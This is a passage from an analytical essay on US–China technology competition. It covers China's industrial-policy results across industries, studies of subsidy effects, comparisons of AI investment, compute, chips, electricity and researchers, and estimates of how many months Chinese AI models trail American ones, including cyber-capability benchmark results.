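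| Lithography machines | 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of capital for a state firm founded in 2023, besides earlier programmes | First five immersion machines in 2026 |

The airliner programme received about as much as the solar industry invested in factories, so budget size does not distinguish the successes from the failures.

Cell performance shows that China holds the frontier in solar panels, which market share alone would not show. In 2022 the Chinese firm LONGi made a silicon cell that converted 26.8% of sunlight to electricity, just beating the 26.7% that Kaneka of Japan reached in 2017. Chinese firms have since set further records, including some for cells that stack a second material on top of the silicon.

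Lithium iron phosphate, the cheap battery chemistry that Chinese firms now dominate, came out of an American university laboratory in the 1990s. Western and Korean makers mostly preferred nickel-based batteries, which store more energy per kilogram. Chinese firms kept improving lithium iron phosphate, and in 2025 the two largest, CATL and BYD, both presented batteries that can add at least 400 kilometres of range in about five minutes. China therefore leads on cost and charging speed, while Korean and Japanese firms remain close competitors on energy stored per kilogram.

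BYD also makes cars, and in 2025 it sold about 2.3 million battery-powered ones, compared with 1.6 million for Tesla. About half of the $231 billion of support for the industry consists of exemptions from sales tax, which add to the total with each car sold. Part of the spending is therefore a result of the industry's growth, and the total is a poor measure of what was spent in advance to achieve it. The race models have the same problem when a leader spends more because it leads.

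### Airliners, jet engines and lithography machines

China founded the state company COMAC in 2008 to build airliners. Its C919 competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 and is about as fuel-efficient, largely because it uses a version of the same Western engine. For about a month in 2025, the American government suspended licences to export that engine to COMAC.

Jet engines are hard to make because the gas that drives the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. Makers cast each blade as a single metal crystal with fine cooling channels inside, and they learn which blades last from thousands of hours of running. Engines must also be very reliable, and a 0.1% chance of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). China's J-20 fighter first flew with Russian engines and has used Chinese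 ones since about 2021, but the Chinese engine meant to replace the Western one in the C919 airliner was still in testing at the end of 2025.

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength, and the immersion type sharpens the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. China cannot buy EUV machines, and Dutch export controls block some of the better DUV machines. China still accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

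China's first immersion machines came from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that combined teams from two older lithography firms. It has delivered five, which chip factories are now testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The company plans about 20 for 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), whose source considers the machine far from matching ASML's. In 2008, ASML introduced the generation of machines that factories used for 28-nanometre chips, so the lag is about 18 years if the Chinese machine works as planned.

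Forecasters disagree about what the deliveries mean. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the July news as evidence against that forecast. But ASML sells more than 120 immersion machines a year and has 98.7% of the market. Twenty machines would be about a sixth of ASML's annual output, and they still have to prove reliable over thousands of wafers. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips.

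Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, one of the two firms whose teams Aishengna absorbed, claims that it buys more than 90% of the key parts for its chipmaking machines in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That share is weak evidence of self-sufficiency if the few imported parts are the hardest to make. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines print on, James reports.

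China has built a prototype EUV machine, though Reuters' sources say production is years away. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's progress to ASML's in 2004. Chipmakers began using ASML's EUV machines in high volume in 2019, 15 years later. If China needed 70% of that time, the average for the imitators Mansfield studied, it would take a little over ten years and reach high-volume use in the second half of the 2030s.

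### Targets set in advance

A fairer test of China's industrial spending compares the results with goals that Chinese officials and firms announced in advance, rather than picking winners in hindsight and looking for what they share. Early versions of Made in China 2025 came with market-share targets, which alarmed China's trading partners, and individual companies published delivery dates.

| Industry | Target | Result |
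|---|---|---|
| Electric and plug-in hybrid cars | 3 million sales in 2025 | Nearly 13 million in 2024 |
| Renewable energy equipment | 80% of the home market by 2025 | Chinese firms supply nearly all solar panels sold in China |
| Industrial robots | 70% of the home market by 2025 | 57% in 2024 |
| C919 airliner | First delivery in 2016 | December 2022 |
| Chips | 70% self-sufficiency by 2025 | Under 25% in 2023 |
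| Lithography for 28-nanometre chips | First machine in 2021 | 2026 |

China beat its target for cars four times over and missed its target for chips by a factor of about three. Both were priorities in the plan, and the chip industry did not lack money. So a forecaster in 2015 who knew only where the government planned to spend would have been right about cars and solar panels, fairly close on robots and wrong about the rest.

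These targets are an imperfect test. Officials probably set them partly based on how well each industry was already doing, so a modest target can make an ordinary result look like a success. Most of the targets also measure domestic sales, which a government can raise by shutting out foreign goods. The targets may also have contributed to China's failure to meet them in chips. The Trump administration cited Made in China 2025 when it began its trade war in 2018, and American export controls on chipmaking followed.

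### Why the results differ

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have grown so complex since the early twentieth century that copying the leader no longer saves a rising state time or money. The F-4 fighter of 1960 ran on about a thousand lines of software, and the F-35 needs several million. Each added part can interfere with the others in ways that engineers discover only by building and testing the whole aircraft. Scholars had often assumed that a rising state could catch up cheaply by copying, as imperial Germany did in the early twentieth century when it built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* within a few years.

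They learn largely tacit know-how, skill that people have but cannot fully write down, so stolen blueprints do not include it. Gilli and Gilli make this point in War on the Rocks by quoting Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The Soviet atomic project fits this view, since its excellent spies saved it perhaps only a year or two.

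Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *Correspondence* (2019), and China's record since then gives some grounds for doubting the theory. The J-20's Chinese engines suggest that complexity delays a determined state but does not stop it. High-speed trains are a harder case for the theory, because they are complicated machines and China has run the world's fastest regular service on conventional rails, at 350 kilometres an hour, since 2017. But in the 2000s its railway ministry bought trains from Japanese and European makers on condition that they build most of them in China and train Chinese engineers. The foreign firms passed on their tacit know-how in person, which ASML and the engine makers have not done.

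China succeeded in electric cars partly because they made old know-how less valuable. Chinese carmakers spent about thirty years in joint ventures with foreign firms without matching their petrol engines and gearboxes, but electric cars need neither. Von Braun reasoned similarly about the Moon race, arguing that a goal that required a new rocket would cancel the Soviet head start.

Volume also matters because manufacturers learn from repetition. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed for each aircraft falls by about 20% whenever total output doubles. Solar panel prices have followed a similar rule, and output has doubled many times. By the end of 2025 COMAC had delivered about 30 C919s, while Airbus had delivered more than 12,000 of the A320 family. That is a difference of nearly nine doublings, so by Wright's rule COMAC would need about seven times as much labour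 per aircraft. The real gap is smaller because COMAC can buy modern tools and hire experienced people, but the firm cannot close it by selling 15 aircraft a year.

Hundreds of Chinese firms have made solar panels and more than a hundred have tried to sell electric cars, while the state assigned airliners and their engines to one company each. Competition therefore correlates well with success. But the state may have chosen single champions in aircraft because development costs so much, in which case the cost and difficulty of the product explain both the lack of competition and the slow progress. Competition is also expensive. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, list destructive competition between local governments as one of China's problems, and a NewsDay column by the IMF researchers, *The hidden costs of China's industrial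 policy*, describes local governments duplicating each other's subsidies for the same national priorities.

Dependence on foreign suppliers hurts China's chipmakers because other governments can cut off those suppliers, and have done so. Dependence alone explains less, since ASML also relies on German lenses and lasers and has its light sources made in America.

Six industries are too few to separate these explanations, since the complex products are also the ones made in low volume by one national champion with restricted supplies. Tacit know-how combined with slow feedback seems to me to explain the failures best. A battery maker can test a new cell and change the production line within weeks, while an engine maker may wait years to learn how its blades wear out.

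### What the subsidies did to firms

Studies of individual firms can use thousands of observations, but they measure productivity and profit more often than whether firms reached the frontier. The most detailed one covers shipbuilding, which also met its targets. In 2006 the government set goals of 15 million tonnes of shipping capacity a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015, and Chinese shipyards reached both several years early.

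Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated how much China spent on shipbuilding subsidies. China does not publish the figures, so they inferred them from changes in shipyards' estimated costs after the policy began. They also used a model of the industry to simulate what would have happened without the subsidies. The subsidies totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), 69% of which helped new shipyards open. China's share of the world market rose by more than 40%, mostly at the expense of Japan and South Korea. Chinese yards' extra lifetime profits equaled only 18% of the subsidies.

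Subsidies for new shipyards did the worst, because they drew in small, inefficient firms. Production and investment subsidies favoured larger, more efficient ones. Returns improved later, when the government directed help to a "White List" of approved yards, although the list favoured state-owned firms over more efficient private ones. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that yards learned from the industry's total output, which counts against production volume as a general explanation for technological leadership. The policy did lower freight rates by about 6%, and naval shipbuilding may have benefited. China became the largest shipbuilder, but South Korean yards still build most liquefied natural gas carriers, which are difficult to build.

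Branstetter and Li (2022) studied the effects of the plan on firms in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*. The government never published a list of the firms it supported, so they searched annual reports for the plan's name. Of 1,657 manufacturers listed on Chinese stock exchanges, 718 mentioned the plan and expected to benefit from it. They compared how these firms and the others changed between 2011 and 2018.

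Firms that mentioned the plan later received about 20% more in innovation subsidies than they otherwise would have. They also raised research spending by about 0.45% of sales, compared with the average firm's total of 3.9%. Their total subsidies did not rise, so the plan seems to have relabelled or redirected money the firms were already getting. Productivity rose by an estimated 1%, with a margin of error from a loss of about 2% to a gain of nearly 5%, and patents and profits did not clearly improve either. Extending the data to 2021 changed little.

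This is good evidence against a large, quick effect on the average participant. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because a few exceptional firms could take an industry there while the average stood still. CATL went public only in 2018, and COMAC was not listed. The study also measures productivity from sales, so it can miss a firm that made much better products while a price war held down its revenue.

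Chinese officials do not seem to be good at picking which firms to subsidize. Direct subsidies to listed companies rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018, and less productive firms tended to receive more, according to Branstetter, Li and Ren in *Picking Winners?* Subsidies overall appear to have slowed firms' later productivity growth, and research subsidies did not raise it. Employment rose, which suggests that protecting jobs was part of the purpose. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that industrial policy lowers economy-wide productivity by about 1.2% because it steers workers and capital to the wrong places.

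Research money is misallocated in the same way. In *From Imitation to Innovation* (2020; published in *Econometrica* in 2022), König, Song and colleagues modelled firms that can improve either by copying better firms or by doing their own research. Copying suits firms far from the frontier, and research suits those near it. In data on Chinese manufacturers from 2007 to 2012, large firms did research even when they were not very productive, because cheap credit and political favour made it profitable, while some more productive firms lacked the means.

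If China halved the variation in these distortions, the model predicts that long-run productivity growth would rise from 3.6% to 4.7% a year. Over twenty years, that difference would make the economy about 24% more productive. In a version of the model where China also learns from abroad, productivity eventually reaches 81% of the world frontier, compared with 46% if the distortions stay as they are. Reducing the distortions changes E in the formula A = E × R^β. Research was also less productive in China, where an innovation project had about a 5% chance of success on average, compared with 9% in Taiwan.

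In the model, a moderate increase in research subsidies speeds up growth, but a very large one draws in firms that would have learned more by copying. Some firms also take the money without doing the research. *Innovation versus imitation* (2022), a summary by the same researchers, estimates that under 10% of firms relabel ordinary costs as research. All of these estimates cover the years before Chinese batteries and electric cars reached the frontier, so research money may be better spent now, at least in those industries.

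## What the United States and China put into AI

China's industrial programmes supported firms with cheap loans, cheap land and state investment funds. Most research totals leave out this support, and so do comparisons of AI spending. The most quoted comparison comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It found that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1.

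### What the ratio of 23 counts

The data company Quid compiles the figures. It counts private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It leaves out takeovers, purchases of minority stakes, sales of shares on the stock market, and large companies' spending on their own AI work. The American figure therefore excludes Google DeepMind's funding, which comes from Google's parent company. The Chinese figure likewise excludes the profits that the hedge fund High-Flyer put into DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories.

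The total measures the money companies raise in a year, which can differ a lot from what they spend. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, a seventh of the American total, and spent about $16 billion on computing. A few rounds of that size can change the ratio substantially. American private investment grew by 160% in 2025 and Chinese investment by 32%, so the ratio was only about 12 a year earlier. From 2013 to 2025, American companies raised $757 billion and Chinese companies $132 billion, a ratio of 5.7.

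### Adding the missing money

Chinese state investment is the best-known omission. Stanford HAI estimates that government guidance funds put $912 billion into companies between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI firms. The AI money averages $7.7 billion a year over those 24 years. Most of the funds date from the later part of the period, so spreading the money over ten years may be fairer, which gives $18.4 billion a year. A newer state fund, announced in March 2025 for AI and other advanced technologies, aims to raise $138 billion over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year.

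The American government's direct contribution is small. According to Stanford HAI, its AI contracts and grants came to about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, or $1.7 billion a year, though this presumably misses classified work. Including public money on both sides lowers the ratio of American to Chinese spending for 2025 from 23 to between 9 and 14. For the whole period since 2013, the ratio falls to about 2.5, although the years for public and private money do not match exactly.

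This correction may be too large, because guidance funds often invest alongside private investors and Quid may already count some of those deals. But it also leaves out cheap loans and land, which could make it too small. Converting at purchasing power parity would raise the Chinese figures further, but only for things bought at Chinese prices, which excludes advanced chips.

Large firms' research budgets also narrow the gap. Their annual reports show that Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent about $93 billion on research and development in 2024. Huawei and Tencent spent about 250 billion yuan, or $35 billion at the market rate, so the two American firms spent about 2.7 times as much. None of the four firms discloses how much of this went to AI, and Huawei's budget also pays for phones and network equipment.

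Capital spending on data centres widens the gap further. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years. *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece in DC Journal, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $70 billion for Chinese cloud companies as a group. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives 2026 as the year of that spending, which would mean the four American companies are spending about 9 times as much. If the forecast was for 2025, the ratio is about 5.5, because the American companies' capital spending has been growing by some 70% a year and would have been about $380 billion in 2025.

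The table adds these sums one after another to the figures for private investment.

| Money counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 |
| Plus public money, yearly average | $288 billion | $20–31 billion | 9–14 |
| Plus research budgets of two large firms on each side, 2024 | $381 billion | $55–66 billion | 6–7 |
| Plus capital spending of large cloud companies, 2026 | $1,031 billion | $125–136 billion | 8 |

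The lower rows cover more money but measure it less accurately. They combine figures from different years, and they count some dollars twice, because an AI start-up that raises money spends much of it renting computers from a cloud company, which then builds more data centres. The capital spending also includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries. Microsoft, for example, has promised $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India.

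The United States outspends China by between 2.5 to 1 and 23 to 1, depending on what is counted. A ratio of around 8 or 9 to 1 seems the most useful for the next year or two, because most of the new spending is on chips and data centers. Counting chips instead of money avoids many of these accounting problems.

### Who has the chips

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. The United States has therefore received about seven times as much as China. The writer Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's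 *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine.

The Chinese total is less certain than the American one. A Federal Reserve note (2026) describes its Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only systems that researchers have verified. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute.

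Those figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in all, or between 1.6 and 2.9 million given the uncertainty about smuggling. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If 72% of those were in the United States, it had between 5 and 9 times as many as China.

Chinese companies also rent computers in other countries. Epoch AI explains that American rules have generally allowed this and that the smuggling estimate leaves it out. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026, in Russian) reports a *South China Morning Post* forecast that this rented capacity will reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million would equal about half the capacity China had at home at the end of 2025.

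A national total does not show how much compute any one laboratory can use. The five American AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran services such as Instagram's recommendation systems. Even so, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all of China, where Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and others share the supply.

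Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. In the race models, that corresponds to a power p of about 0.5. If p were 0.2, the average economists find for research spending in general, the same advantage would make research only 1.3 times as fast.

### One site in Inner Mongolia

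Satellite photographs offer a check on these totals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI examined a large data centre that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has built in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power each building could take by counting the cooling units on its roof, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They left out one part of the campus that had too few cooling towers to hold many AI chips. The remaining four buildings have room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

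Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Cottier and Bye estimated that they held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, assuming that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. Each 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100. The site therefore has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

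Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. It cost about $6.4 billion. Two more buildings should bring it to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The size of individual sites is a poor measure of national totals, since a country could spread the same compute over many sites. It matters more for training a single very large model, which is easiest when the chips are close together. China is trying to reduce the need for large sites with a network that links data centres in 40 cities, and its operators claim it is 98% as efficient as a single site, Introl reports.

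### Export controls and chip production

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In December 2024 it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Memory is the main limit. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips. The others rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, or on slower memory that suits fewer tasks.

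American export decisions can change China's supply of AI chips faster than Huawei can. In January 2026 the American government began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, an older chip that does about as many calculations per second as the H100. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), the rule could allow up to a million H200s, which is more compute than Huawei will produce that year. Three million would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Beijing also affects the supply, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's weaker H20 chip.

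In November 2026 Washington and American AI companies took steps against chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones (Parekh 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). If the limits on renting hold, the forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 is probably too high.

### Electricity

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) finds that China leads in energy, while the United States and its allies dominate chips and cloud computing. China generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States. In 2024 its data centres used about 140 terawatt-hours and American ones between 184 and 231, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. That is about 1.4% of China's supply and 4% to 5% of America's.

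In China, cheap power partly makes up for weaker chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's data centres use about 1.1. Huawei also partly offsets the lower performance of each chip by linking 384 of them into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. DeepSeek plans to order a large number of Huawei chips for a planned site of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

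However, plentiful electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. If all of China's 2 million H100-equivalents used as much power as Horinger's, they would consume about 37 terawatt-hours a year before cooling, less than 0.4% of the country's supply. China could power ten times as many chips without much trouble. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, suggest that China's power buildout could help narrow the gap in AI, but that depends on the country getting the chips.

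### Researchers

China trains more of the leading AI researchers than the United States but employs fewer. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a major AI conference in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. By this measure, the United States led China in people by 1.5 to 1, a far smaller lead than it had in money or chips. One conference is a narrow sample, and the figures are four years old.

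They may also overstate the American position today. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Most of those who arrived earlier are still there, so the decline will affect the total gradually, over years.

China relies less than it used to on foreign training for its AI researchers. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever studied or worked at an American institution. DeepSeek is one company with an unusual preference for hiring young local graduates, so other Chinese laboratories may differ.

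Wang argues that Chinese researchers go to American laboratories for the higher pay, the talented colleagues and the much larger supply of compute. China's shortage of chips therefore drives some of its researchers abroad. In the United States, part of the extra money goes on bidding for the same few people, as Goolsbee found with defence research. In 2025 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, offered enormous pay to researchers he hoped to hire and delivered soup to them by hand.

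### The scarcest input on each side

In the United States the scarcest input is probably connections to the electricity grid, which can take years to arrange. Chips are also in short supply, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. But American companies can outbid others for Nvidia's output, so more money still gets them more compute. Money may eventually become their limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres worldwide is approaching $1 trillion a year, and it already takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies.

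In China, the scarcest input is advanced chips, especially the memory inside them. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's best 2026 chip will cost about $20,000. At that price, an extra $10 billion from Chinese companies would pay for 500,000 chips, but there is only enough Chinese-made memory for 240,000. The rest of the money would push up prices or go to smugglers.

Spending on memory plants and chip factories can increase the supply of chips over several years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese plants expand. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory.

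## How far ahead the United States is in AI, and why

By most measures, the best Chinese AI models perform about as well as the best American ones did four to eight months earlier. This is a short lag for a country with about a seventh of America's compute, and some widely quoted figures make it look even shorter.

### Ratings and percentages

The best known of those figures, 2.7%, comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 and compares ratings on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena calculates ratings from these votes, much as chess federations do from game results. According to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), the top American model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, 1,503 to 1,464.

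Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one model is d points ahead of another, the chance that a voter prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d = 39, P is 56%, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it is not meaningful because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points, it would grow to 8.4%.

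China has gained on this measure. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, so voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. But votes are a poor guide to how well models do difficult work, because many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well and people also vote for a pleasant style.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage of test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

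Test scores start at zero, so the gap between two models can be given as a percentage of the leader's score, but its size depends on how hard the test is. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so DeepSeek's score was 3% lower. On a programming test, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so DeepSeek's score was 44% lower. As models approach full marks on a set of tests, the gap shrinks even if the follower is no closer to the leader on harder tasks.

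### The lag in months

Measuring the gap in time avoids these problems but requires a good measure of performance. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculates the lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. Between 2023 and late 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag came early, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

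CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. DeepSeek's published results showed it level with American models only two months old. CAISI estimated the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark task together. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

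CAISI is an American government office, and several of its choices are open to question. It combined five equally weighted fields into a single number, which hides how much the gap varied between them. V4 Pro was within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, so most of the lag comes from hacking, programming and abstract puzzles. The hacking score rested on a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's result from a subset of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check the programming test with the largest gap, because CAISI has not published it. CAISI also ran every model with the same standard software, which may suit some models better than others.

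CAISI's findings are more credible because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. Unpublished tests are also useful because developers cannot train their models for them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so public benchmarks probably make the lag look shorter than it is.

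There are several estimates for later models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses much the same method as before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill, and published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Epoch AI has its own hacking index, which Barry applies to another Z.ai model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 measured Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on two general indexes.

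| Chinese model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Five fields, CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Four fields, CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, AISI | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Hacking, Barry | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch Capabilities Index, scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hacking, AISI | About 4 |

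CAISI's estimates of the U.S. lead fell from eight months to six, but this may not be real progress. The June model's results cover four fields and leave out abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro had scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5.

The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ by more than three months because the indexes weight skills differently. Short programming tasks and agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps, make up 58% of the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Chinese developers have concentrated on these skills. If the trends in July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's. Extending either trend that far is risky, but I would trust Epoch AI's broader index more.

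Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, came out in October 2026. At launch it scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). American companies soon moved further ahead. By early December, K3.1 Pro's score of 46 to 47 was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

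These figures all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so it requires a forecast. The two lags are equal only if the follower keeps pace with the leader. In July scaling01 estimated that Moonshot or Z.ai would match the overall score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, nearly nine months after its release, with a range of about 7 to 12 months.

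According to some recent forecasts, the gap will grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may be delayed until 2027.

### Hacking skill

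Hacking tests show how a short lag can come with a large difference in performance. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, partly with a benchmark of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

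The gap was so wide because American models had just made a sudden improvement. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest gains in hacking skill since its testing began. A Chinese model four or five months behind had not yet made a similar gain. A few months earlier, the same lag would have meant a much smaller difference in scores.

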